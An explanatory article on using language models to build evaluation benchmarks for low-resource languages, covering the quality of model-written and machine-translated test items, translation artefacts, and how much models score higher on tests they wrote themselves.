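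The linguists also concede that their labels may be biased, because they knew which sets were synthetic or machine-translated and were writing a paper about flawed benchmarks. Their results would have been more convincing if they had labelled a mix of model-written and human-written items without knowing which were which. They left out two sets that some of them had helped to create. Most importantly, they did not measure whether the flaws change which model ranks first. A test with many bad items may still rank models correctly if the errors affect every model's score equally, though Ingimundarson and colleagues argue that such a test does harm anyway once developers start to optimise their models for it.

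### Large differences between languages

Icelandic and Faroese are both small Germanic languages with active Wikipedias, so we can infer little from them about languages elsewhere. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* provides more varied evidence, from ten languages. Several models wrote short sentences, and native-speaking linguists rated how readable and natural each one was from 1 to 7 and recorded whether it was grammatical. The table gives the results for two models tested in all ten languages.

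| Language | Speakers (millions) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, naturalness | GPT-4o, naturalness | Claude sentences judged grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 54 | 6.14 | 5.59 | 93% |
| Bambara | 10 | 6.08 | 3.72 | 82% |
| Northern Somali | 22 | 6.06 | 6.03 | 49% |
| Dholuo | 5 | 5.91 | 3.45 | 78% |
| Chichewa | 9.7 | 5.88 | 5.73 | 75% |
| Wolof | 5.5 | 5.77 | 5.04 | 93% |
| Twi | 9 | 5.53 | 4.67 | 62% |
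| Hausa | 50 | 5.14 | 5.67 | 38% |
| Kinande | 10 | 3.61 | 1.77 | 26% |
| Kanuri | 9.6 | 2.67 | 1.55 | 2% |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how well models write it. Kanuri has almost twice as many speakers as Dholuo, but hardly any of the Kanuri sentences were grammatical. The choice of model also makes a big difference in some languages and almost none in others. A team that tried only GPT-4o might have given up on Bambara and Dholuo, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote quite well. The Hausa and Northern Somali sentences again sounded acceptable but contained many errors. The models wrote these simple sentences without a source document, so the ratings do not apply directly to test questions.

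A follow-up on Kanuri also shows the risk of relying on one or two reviewers. Ten native speakers rated the same 400 sentences, meant to be in Kanuri, from four models. Three rated GPT-4o's sentences highest, and two of those three gave them averages of 6.6 or more. The other seven gave them averages of 1.4 or less. The lead reviewer explained that GPT-4o had written good Hausa, not Kanuri. The reviewers who liked the sentences had apparently judged them as Hausa, although the instructions called for a low rating in that case.

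With a single reviewer, the project might therefore have concluded that GPT-4o writes excellent Kanuri. For four of the ten languages, including Kanuri, ratings varied more between reviewers than between models. The team calculated that even moderately reliable ratings of the Claude models' Kanuri would require five or six reviewers, each rating 35 to 50 sentences. For the OpenAI models, ten reviewers were not enough. FoQA had two reviewers and WikiQA-IS had one. The problem is probably less serious there, since Faroese and Icelandic have established written standards and the reviewers worked from detailed guidelines, but neither project published a measure of agreement between independent reviewers of its items.

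### What newer generators change

The results so far all come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. In languages with a fair amount of text, better models make fewer grammatical errors, and the remaining faults tend to be factual. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that people had written about customs in particular Indonesian provinces. It then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to replace the name of the province with a clue, in both Indonesian and English. For example, in a question about which cloth a woman buys as a gift, the model replaced the name North Sumatra with a description of it as the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance.

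The team checked 3,000 of the resulting questions by hand. It found 57% acceptable, 8% slightly unnatural or in need of small improvements, and 9% ambiguous because the clue fitted several provinces. The remaining 26% had serious faults because they contained a false statement, gave away the answer or made no sense. Clues based on rankings were the worst, and 68% of them had serious faults. One described South Kalimantan as third in its region for wetland rice, when it is second. The model had written these clues from memory, and basing them on a document would probably have prevented many such errors. Reviewers also find these faults harder to judge than grammar. When two native speakers rated the sample, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level) averaged 0.54 and fell to 0.35 for the most complicated type of clue.

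For languages with very little text, newer models still have trouble with the language itself. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) had two native speakers per language rate the fluency of text by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini from 1 to 5. It compared a plain prompt with one that included three human-written examples and one that added 300 words from a dictionary. The table gives the average ratings for 15-word sentences.

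| Language | Plain prompt | With examples | With examples and dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.91 |
| Vietnamese | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.02 |
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

With the plain prompt, Indonesian scored 3.29 points higher than Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia, on a scale that spans 4 points. Adding examples and a dictionary helped most in the languages the model was weakest in, but the Hitu sentences still scored below 3. In Vietnamese and Javanese, the dictionary made the text worse. The Vietnamese dictionary lacked many everyday words. The Javanese one mainly covered the variety spoken in Yogyakarta, while the annotator spoke the Arekan dialect and found some of the words unfamiliar. A reviewer who spoke another dialect might have rated the same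 sentences higher, so a project needs to decide which dialect it is testing before it recruits reviewers.

All three generators come from the cheapest tier of their model families, and the larger models of late 2026 may do better. But other recent studies also report shortcomings in model-written data. Winkler and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini for their Bavarian data because it wrote the best dialect of nine models, but the data was still not high quality. Stenlund, Simonsen and colleagues (2026) found that model-written instructions are a cheap way to train models in the largest Nordic languages but are insufficient for Icelandic.

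When native speakers are scarce, a model can check the items instead. *ADAGE* (2026), a method for building tests of reasoning by analogy, uses three model judges. They flagged 38% of the Amharic test items, compared with 4% of the Arabic and 0.7% of the Japanese items. Some of the Amharic flags reflect the judges' own weakness in the language. For 8% of the Amharic items, none of the three produced a usable verdict, and their average ratings for naturalness ranged from 3.28 to 4.92 out of 5. The flagged items stayed in the test, so its users cannot reliably tell how many are bad.

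Sinanta and colleagues could measure this kind of error directly because they had human ratings of the same text. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate fluency, and its average rating in Indonesian almost matched that of the native speakers. Its ratings were too high on average by about 0.4 points in Vietnamese and Javanese, by 0.6 in Minangkabau and Acehnese, and by 1.19 in Hitu, where they had almost no relation to the native speakers' ratings.

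## Is it better to write questions in the language or to translate them?

Questions that a model writes directly in a small language contain many faults, so test makers often translate a test that people have already written, usually in English. Because such a test comes with reference answers, the translating model doesn't have to supply any facts, and its factual errors are less likely to become the standard. However, translation can introduce errors or unnatural wording, known as translation artefacts, which can make a question impossible to answer or give the answer away.

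### How translation changes a question

Ingimundarson and colleagues found many artefacts in their audit of Icelandic tests, several of them in two machine-translated versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions. One question asks how people benefit from a process that Louis Pasteur created to reduce the bacteria in milk. One Icelandic version changes his name to "Louis Guðmundsson", presumably because the translating model was instructed to replace foreign names with Icelandic ones. This is harmless for invented characters, but here it prevents a model taking the test from using information about Pasteur, though the model could still work out the answer from the mention of milk and bacteria.

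Scientific terms caused more trouble. Another question asks which protist (a type of simple organism) is a "bi-flagellate autotroph". One version leaves that phrase in English and translates "protist" as *mótefni* ("antibody"). The other uses *tvíflagella*, which is not an Icelandic word. A third question consists only of the word *gös* ("gases") repeated 399 times, which suggests that nobody checked the file before releasing it.

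A test labelled "human-translated" may still have been machine-translated. Belebele's creators say that fluent experts translated the reading comprehension test without machine translation. In one Icelandic item, the answer options are all places and the correct one is Turkey, but it is translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*, the country. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

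These artefacts make questions harder, but others make them easier. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns. In the English sentence, a girl eats fewer beans than meat "because the _ made her full". English grammar allows either noun, so the model has to reason that the girl was full from what she ate more of. In the Estonian machine translation, the verb *tegi* ("made") is singular and "beans" is plural, so only "meat" fits, and a model can answer from grammar alone. The human translator removed the clue by writing that the girl "became full from" the missing noun. In languages with grammatical gender, word endings can also reveal the answer, and *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a translation method that removes such endings.

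It is less clear that leftover traces of English raise scores in general. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, translated Chinese versions of English questions back into English and compared scores with those on the originals. Three GPT models scored an average of 2.2 points lower on the back-translated questions. This might be because translation lost helpful cues in the originals, or equally because the second translation added errors. When Lin and colleagues left out one model whose replies often lacked a readable answer, they could no longer distinguish the difference from zero.

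### How many translated items are valid

The auditors judged 20% of the sampled items valid and 37% severely flawed in the ARC version used by EuroEval, a set of public rankings for European languages. In the version used by the Icelandic company Miðeind, they judged 55% valid and 7% severely flawed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both translations, so the difference presumably comes from the instructions or the processing around the model. A translation system can do well on average and still spoil many test items, because one wrong term can ruin an item. In a 2024 translation competition, human evaluators gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.9 out of 100 for English to Icelandic, and human translators 93.1.

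HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, did much worse. None of the three linguists marked any of the 250 sampled items as valid. Their agreement on this set was low (an alpha of 0.22), but only because they disagreed about whether items were flawed or severely flawed. By contrast, they found no severely flawed items among 109 from the Icelandic WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland. WinoGrande consists of single everyday sentences without scientific terms, which may have helped, but the Estonian results suggest that these sentences are hard to translate by machine.

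A larger study of Turkish had less clear-cut results. For *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages*, Cengiz, Sever and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 random items from each of 17 widely used Turkish datasets, many of them translated. Three annotators judged each item on six criteria: correctness of the answer, grammar, coherence, fluency, use of technical terms, and fit with Turkish culture. A dataset passed if the majority accepted at least 90% of its items on every criterion. Five datasets passed and 12 (about 70%) failed.

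These results don't show that translation caused the failures. The five datasets that passed include MMLU-Pro-TR, a set of exam questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated under human oversight, and XCOPA, which people translated. The 12 that failed include a collection of real Turkish tweets, which did very badly on grammar. Poor grammar is unsurprising in tweets, and it isn't a fault if the dataset is meant for detecting offensive language. Cengiz and colleagues also acknowledge that the 90% threshold is a rule of thumb. Their study is stronger evidence that datasets need checking than that any one way of making them is best.

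### What the errors do to scores

Ojastu and colleagues tested 12 models on four versions of WinoGrande's 1,767 test items to measure the effect of translation. A translation student and a professional translator produced the human translation. GPT-4o produced one machine translation from a short prompt. GPT-4.1 produced the other from long prompts with worked examples, a list of Estonian names in all 14 grammatical cases, and instructions about the problems the team had found in GPT-4o's version. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

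| Models tested | English original | Human translation | Machine, short prompt | Machine, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary | 88.2 | 87.8 | 81.4 | 81.1 |
| Four larger open | 80.3 | 74.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 |
| Three small open | 55.7 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The proprietary models score about seven points lower in Estonian than in English on the machine-translated test, but almost the same on the human-translated one. Using only the machine translation would therefore overstate the loss from switching to Estonian. With the detailed prompt, the meaning changed in 11.8% of the items the translator compared, down from 15.2%, but this barely affected the scores.

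Some of the errors were already in the English. The human translators found and repaired 89 items that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Machine translation carries such mistakes over and sometimes makes them worse. On these items, the larger open models averaged 73.0% in the human translation and 44.9% in the detailed machine translation, which is worse than guessing.

Machine-translated questions can lower models' scores without much changing their ranking. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human translations and Google Translate versions of the same English questions in 30 languages, with 11 models answering both. Every model scored lower on average on the machine translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points. But the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and differed only in three swaps between neighbouring models whose scores did not differ significantly.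 The effect on individual languages was much less consistent. One model lost 22 points in one language, while in Russian, Swedish and Urdu the models on average scored higher on the machine translations. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose between models, but should be careful about using it to decide which language needs more work.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, reached a similar result for official EU languages. They used several models to mark errors in machine-translated questions and tested eight models on those questions. The chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 points lower when the translation contained a marked error, even after they accounted for whether the model could answer the English original. When they estimated what the scores would have been without errors, the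 models' ranking hardly changed. The best of the error-marking models agreed only moderately with professional translators, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026), by contrast, found that the models it tested did no worse on machine-translated questions than on human-translated ones. It took 25 reading and mathematics questions from PISA, the international school study, and compared their official human translations into 43 languages, including Icelandic and Kazakh, with Google Translate versions. Claude 4.5 models answered 92.3% of the official versions correctly and 92.8% of the machine versions, and GPT-5.1 scored 89.5% and 90.1%. Many of the questions were too easy to reveal a difference, but accuracy was no lower on the machine versions of the hardest ones either.

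The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement with the Estonian study. A model can use the rest of a long reading passage to work out a mistranslated word, and it can still do a calculation when the grammar is awkward, whereas a WinoGrande item is a single sentence that depends on a small contrast. The tested models were also newer and stronger than most of those in the other studies. Still, 25 questions is a small sample, and equal scores don't show that a native speaker would accept the translations.

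### Questions about somewhere else

Even a perfect translation keeps the topics of the original. One ARC question is about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada, which Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt is relevant to Icelandic pupils. Ojastu and colleagues adapted 53 items for Estonia. In one, they changed a contrast between a city and a desert, where a cactus in the yard is common, to one between the mainland and an island, where people expect juniper. Ojastu and colleagues also mention an assessment of WinoGrande translations into 11 African languages, which found 20.6% of the examples culturally inappropriate.

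Sometimes a test's whole design doesn't fit the language. GAMBIT+, a test for gender bias, needs pairs of translations that differ only in the grammatical gender of an occupation. Icelandic generally uses masculine job titles for everyone, and 381 of the 394 in an earlier list were masculine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generated the translations, therefore used feminine forms that don't exist, including one for "writer". Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that these forms have affected the test's bias results for Icelandic.

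The importance of foreign content depends on what the test is for. Hupkes and Bogoychev also had native speakers write questions about locally important topics, and compared models' scores on these with their scores on the questions translated from English. For individual languages, a model's two scores differed by up to 22 points. But when scores were averaged over all languages, the models ranked in the same order on both sets of questions.

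Results for a single language can be quite different from that average. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated versions of MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Between translated MMLU and Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, tau was 0.89, and the same five models came top. Between translated MMLU and a set of questions about Swedish people and events, it was only 0.51. Translated MMLU scores did not significantly improve predictions of a model's knowledge of Sweden once its size and its score on a Swedish reading test were taken into account. The questions about Sweden were also the only ones without answer options, so part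 of the gap may come from the format.

### Writing in English about a text in the language

*SynDARin* combines the two approaches to make an Armenian test. The model writes in English, its best language, but the text that the tested model reads is Armenian that people wrote. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles that exist in both English and Armenian, and keep the pairs that are similar in length, on the assumption that their content is then similar too. This gave 300 pairs.
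2. Have GPT-4 write ten multiple-choice questions about each English paragraph, with an answer that appears in it word for word.
3. Translate the questions and answers into Armenian with Google Translate.
4. Keep an item only if the translated answer also occurs in the Armenian paragraph. The program accepts approximate matches, because Armenian words change form, and also compares meanings using an embedding model.

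The last step filtered 3,000 items down to 1,235. Two English speakers read 50 of the English items and found 98% answerable. Two native Armenian speakers then tried to answer the 247 items set aside for testing, mixed with 100 that the filter had rejected. They found 87% of the rejected items unanswerable, which suggests that most of the discarded items were rightly removed. Bad translation was a reason for 51% of the unanswerable items before filtering and 5% afterwards.

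The remaining items were still far from perfect, since the annotators answered only 75% of them correctly. The most common problem was missing information. Two paragraphs of equal length can contain different facts, and the filter checks only that the answer occurs in the Armenian text, not that the text supports it. If a paragraph mentions 1920 only as the year a composer moved to Yerevan, the filter would still accept "1920" as the answer to a question about when she wrote her first opera. These gaps also make the models' scores hard to interpret. The best model, Command-R+, scored 70.9%, about four points below the native speakers, so many of its "errors" may be faults in the test.

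The method also needs an article in both languages. That limits it to topics that English Wikipedia covers, and excludes languages with almost no Wikipedia of their own.

### Does direct writing avoid the problem?

Questions that a model writes directly in the language can still show the influence of English. Ingimundarson and colleagues warn that generating data with a model can be "tantamount to machine-translating data" in the quality of the text. Their own results fit this warning, since fewer than half of the directly written MultiWikiQA items were valid, a worse result than for the better ARC translation. The comparison is rough because the models and types of question differ, but it gives no sign that direct writing is safer when nobody corrects the output.

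One reason is that a model that has seen little of a language may borrow from a larger one, as GPT-4-turbo did when it put an Icelandic word into a Faroese question. It may borrow more than single words. When Sapenov and Savelka gave Claude questions in Kazakh, it reasoned partly in Russian, which they noticed because one of them speaks both languages. If a model also works out the questions it writes in Russian or English before putting them into Kazakh, then those questions are translations too, but without a visible source text. This is speculative, because Sapenov and Savelka observed a model answering questions rather than writing them.

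Topics can carry over from English too. Ingimundarson and colleagues cite earlier research in which models reproduced English-centred cultural assumptions even when prompted in another language. Grounding questions in a source text helps a lot, because a model working from an article about an Icelandic philosopher is unlikely to ask about rainfall in Nevada. But it can still pick the facts that an English-speaking quiz writer would find interesting, and checking the grammar and answers would not catch that.

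Translation therefore brings in foreign content, while direct writing relies on the generator's weaker command of the language. For mathematics or general science, where foreign content matters little, translating a good English test and having a native speaker correct it seems the better choice. For knowledge of a place and its culture, a translated test has the wrong questions however good the translation, so it makes more sense to write questions from local documents. Both methods still need someone who reads the language. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) points out that machine translation also tends to be worse in languages with fewer resources, so the need is greatest where such readers are hardest to find.

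None of these studies compared questions a model translated with questions the same model wrote directly in the language about the same facts, using blind ratings from native speakers. A few hundred items in one language would be enough for a first comparison.

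## Does a model score higher on a test it wrote?

A model that writes questions directly in a language usually writes the reference answers too, and developers may later test the same model on them. Experiments in English suggest that models tend to score higher on tests they wrote, mostly because they repeat their own wrong reference answers. Results from Faroese and Icelandic seem to contradict this, but people had corrected those tests, removing many of the wrong reference answers.

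### Measuring the advantage

A model may score high on its own test because the test is easy, not because the model has an unfair advantage. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared each model with others that took the same test. Seven models wrote multiple-choice tests in mathematics and language understanding: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model then took all of these tests and two human-written ones, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions).

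If $s_t(m)$ is the accuracy of model $m$ on test $t$, its relative score is that accuracy divided by the average accuracy of $K$ reference models:

$$R_t(m) = \frac{s_t(m)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_t(m_k)}$$

The model's self-bias is its relative score on its own test minus its relative score on the human-written test:

$$B(m) = R_{\text{own}}(m) - R_{\text{human}}(m)$$

Self-bias here means the advantage a model gets from writing the questions and reference answers, not from grading. Suppose a model scores 77% on its own test, where the average is 70%, and 60% on the human-written test, where the average is also 60%. Dividing each score by the test's average gives relative scores of 1.10 and 1.00. The model's self-bias is the difference, 0.10.

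The average self-bias of the seven models, as a fraction of the average score, was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test with an average score of 70%, these would correspond to about 7 and 4 percentage points, enough to change the order of closely matched models.

The values for individual models are less reliable, because Yuan and colleagues found signs that some models had already seen the human-written questions. This doesn't affect the averages, since the seven models were also the reference group and their relative scores on any one test average exactly 1, even if some models had an advantage.

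A more serious problem is that dividing by the average doesn't fully correct for difficulty. For example, a strong model might write a hard test on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 40%, while the weak model writes an easy test on which the strong one scores 95% and the weak one 90%. On a human-written test of medium difficulty, the strong model might score 80% and the weak one 65%. The formula then gives both models a positive self-bias, 0.10 for the strong one and 0.08 for the weak one, even if neither test favours its writer. Some of the measured advantage could reflect stronger models writing harder tests.

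An earlier study found a smaller and less consistent effect. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, had six models generate English data for three tasks: recognising what a user wants, finding names in a text, and rating how similar two sentences are. For each model, they took its lead over the average score on its own data and subtracted its lead over the average on the other models' data. The results ranged from 6 points out of 100 for Mixtral-8x7B to about −4 for Llama-3-8B. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that small models favour their own data and large ones don't. The evidence is thin, since GPT-4o had a larger advantage than GPT-4o mini, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data.

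### Style, topics and wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might do better on its own test. The model may find its own style of writing easier to understand, choose topics it is good at, and give wrong reference answers that it later repeats. They measured each effect by letting the model influence one part of the test while people, or a stand-in for people, supplied the rest.

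| Source of self-bias | Questions | Reference answers | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Human-written, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |
| Favoured topics | Written by the model, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Wrong reference answers | Human-written | The model | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |

Wrong answers had by far the largest effect, possibly because competition problems are harder than the questions a model writes for itself, so the model makes more mistakes when it answers them. The percentages are shares of the three effects added together, not of the total self-bias. In mathematics, the three effects add up to 0.137 but the total self-bias was only 0.103, so the effects must overlap or behave differently in combination.

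Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to measure the effect of favoured topics because human annotation of so many tests was impractical. This is a weakness, because two of the seven generators also came from OpenAI. If o3-mini shares some of those two models' mistakes, the measured effect of favoured topics would include the effect of those mistakes. The other two rows don't depend on o3-mini. The effect of wrong answers is less open to the objection about difficulty, because every model answered the same human-written questions.

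Models can favour themselves even when all the reference answers are right. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had models ask each other what a piece of code would output, and ran the code to get the correct answer. They found that models could write questions that suited their own abilities. But the prompts encouraged models to write questions that they could answer and their competitors couldn't, so the result doesn't show that models do this in ordinary test writing. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also found that a model had an advantage in translation when it wrote only the texts to translate, and a larger one when it also graded the translations.

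### Why a model matches its own answers

Yuan and colleagues also prove that, on average, models agree more with their own reference answers than with those of other models. Suppose model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question with probability $p_i(y)$. If it writes the reference answer and later answers the question afresh, the chance that the two match is $\sum_y p_i(y)^2$. If model $j$ wrote the reference answer, the chance is $\sum_y p_i(y)\,p_j(y)$. For any two models, the average chance of matching their own answers exceeds the chance of matching each other's by

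$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \bigl(p_i(y) - p_j(y)\bigr)^2,$$

which is never negative and is zero only if both models give every answer with the same probability.

Suppose two models are asked when the Faroe Islands gained home rule. One answers "1946" 80% of the time and "1948" otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Each model matches its own reference answer 68% of the time but the other's only 32% of the time. These rates don't depend on which year is right, so the model that usually gives the wrong year benefits just as much on its own test.

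A model scores higher on a test it wrote only on average, and a model that answers inconsistently can score higher against another model's reference answers. Suppose a model answers a question with "1948" 60% of the time and "1946" the other 40%. If it also wrote the reference answer, it matches that answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the reference answer came from a model that always writes "1948", it would match 60% of the time.

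### An example with 15 wrong answers

Suppose a model writes a test of 100 questions, and 15 of the reference answers are wrong. That error rate is realistic. When Yuan and colleagues had o3-mini check the generated mathematics tests, it marked about 12% of the reference answers as wrong on average, from 7% for QwQ-32B to 18% for Qwen-Plus.

The generator and another model take the generator's 100-question test, in which 15 reference answers are wrong. Each model correctly answers 70 of the other 85 questions and 3 of the 15. On the remaining 12, the generator always gives the same wrong answer as the reference, while the other model does so on only 3 and gives a different wrong answer on 9.

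| | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and marked correct | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, but marked correct | 12 | 3 |
| Correct, but marked wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, and marked wrong | 15 | 24 |
| Score on the test | 82 | 73 |
| True score | 73 | 73 |

The two models are equally good, but the generator scores nine points higher. With only these two models as the reference group, the formula gives the generator a self-bias of 0.058, the same as the average Yuan and colleagues found in language understanding.

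The result can be even more misleading. If the rival knew the true answer to all 12 questions where it didn't repeat the generator's mistake, its true score would be 82. On the test, it would still score 73 and the generator 82, the reverse of their true scores. A model that knew every answer would score only 85, three points more than the generator.

### How often models make the same mistake

The example assumes that the generator usually repeats its mistakes and that the rival rarely shares them. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for both assumptions. It examines questions where a model gave the same wrong answer 16 times in a row, even with some randomness in its output. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many consistent errors, so a better generator may not make fewer consistent errors.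 Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Different models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often, as did more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

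In the example, the rival gave a wrong answer to 12 of the 15 questions. If it had made the same mistake as the generator on 60% of those, it would have scored about 77, and the generator's lead would have shrunk from nine points to five. At 87%, the rival would have scored about 80, and the lead would have shrunk to two. The test would have been no more accurate, though, because both models' scores would have been too high.

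When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models on the exam questions, the scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the answers, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A test written by an older model may therefore underrate newer models that no longer make its mistakes.

### When people supply the answers

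If wrong reference answers cause most of the self-bias, it should largely disappear when people supply the answers instead. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) came close to testing this in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*. They had GPT-4-turbo, the same version that wrote FoQA, produce new questions for two English reading comprehension sets: DROP, which requires calculation or comparison, and CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands what a negation implies. One researcher removed invalid questions. Three people then answered each remaining question, and the team kept those on which at least two agreed. The table shows F1 for DROP and accuracy for CondaQA, both out of 100.

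| Tested model | DROP, human questions | DROP, model questions | CondaQA, human questions | CondaQA, model questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (generator) | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

The model-written questions were easier for every model, but GPT-4-turbo, which generated them, did not consistently benefit more than the others. It gained 22.5 points on DROP, compared with an average of 20.4 for the other four models, and 3.0 on CondaQA, compared with 7.8. Yuan and colleagues' formula would give GPT-4-turbo a self-bias of about 0.03 on DROP and −0.05 on CondaQA.

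This fits the finding that wrong answers are the main problem, though the evidence comes from only one generator. GPT-4o and o3-mini, which like the generator come from OpenAI, gained more on CondaQA than the two unrelated models. Being related to the generator may have helped them, but then it is odd that the generator itself gained so little, and DROP shows no such pattern.

### The Faroese test before and after correction

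Simonsen and colleagues directly tested whether GPT-4-turbo scores higher on Faroese questions in its own wording. They compared its scores on the FoQA questions that a native speaker had corrected with its scores on the versions it had originally written. It did significantly better on the corrected questions (p = 0.0007 for F1 and 0.0185 for exact match), which they found surprising.

This result is less surprising if the corrections made the questions clearer. A wrong word in a question can lead even the model that wrote it to answer incorrectly, and any benefit from familiar wording would have to outweigh this effect to show up in the comparison. The corrected questions also probably kept much of the model's original style, since the annotator fixed mistakes rather than writing new questions.

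An unrelated model would have been a useful control. Suppose correction raised GPT-4-turbo's score by three points and the unrelated model's by six. The faults in the original questions would then have lowered GPT-4-turbo's score less than the other model's, which is what self-bias predicts. Simonsen and colleagues report the comparison only for GPT-4-turbo, which generated the questions.

The comparison also can't detect the effect of wrong reference answers, because the annotator corrected only the questions and any mistake in an answer would remain. At most, the result is evidence against a large advantage from familiar wording.

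The overall FoQA scores are also inconclusive. GPT-4-turbo came first with an F1 of 77.6, but GPT-4o scored 77.1, and the difference is within the reported margins of error. GPT-4o-mini scored 75.2, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is far smaller than the leading models, scored 73.6. The GPT-4-turbo tested was an earlier version than the one that wrote the questions. The ranking includes no leading model from another company, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models had an advantage over equally capable rivals.

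### The Icelandic test that its generator didn't win

The Icelandic results look like stronger evidence against self-bias. GPT-4-turbo wrote WikiQA-IS and GPT-4o graded it, but the model with the highest score came from a competitor. Arnardóttir and colleagues gave each reply 0, 0.5 or 1 point and report these scores out of 100:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.7 |
| o1-preview | 44.5 |
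| Claude 3 Opus | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o (two versions) | 38.0 and 37.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.8 |
| GPT-4 variants | 23.8 to 31.0 |

However, a model can gain an unfair advantage from writing a test and still not come first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be much better at questions about Iceland than the GPT-4 models. If writing the test raised GPT-4-turbo's score from 25 to 30, it would still be well behind Claude. Detecting that five-point gain would require comparing the same models on an independent test of Icelandic culture and history.

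The self-bias on this test is also probably small. The native speaker's corrections should have removed many of the wrong reference answers. The tested models also had to answer without the articles, so if GPT-4-turbo misread an article and wrote a wrong reference answer, it is not especially likely to repeat that mistake from memory. The low scores of the GPT-4 variants fit this explanation, because these models usually couldn't reproduce answers that a model of the same family had written.

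A large advantage is more likely in a reading comprehension test that nobody has corrected, such as MultiWikiQA. The tested model receives the same article that Gemini 1.5 Pro used to generate the test, so a Gemini model could misread the article in the same way and have its wrong answer marked correct.

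## Why is the advantage larger in low-resource languages?

Models can have an advantage on tests they write in English, but the advantage seems to be larger in languages they handle poorly. The main evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran translation and chat experiments in languages with very different amounts of digital text. They argue that a model with a weak command of a language relies on a few patterns of its own, so it produces text that is unlike any other model's and that it handles better than other models do. This fits the advantage from writing a test fairly well, but it can't explain why the models also favoured their own translations of texts that people had written.

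### Three models test one another

The experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, three of the strongest models of 2025. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba (spoken in Zambia), Aymara (Bolivia and Peru), Luo (Kenya, also called Dholuo) and Kurdish. Xu and colleagues adapted fill-in-the-blank prompts from Pombal and colleagues to encourage variety. All three models translated every text into English. The model that had written the text then graded the translations from 1 to 6 without a reference translation.

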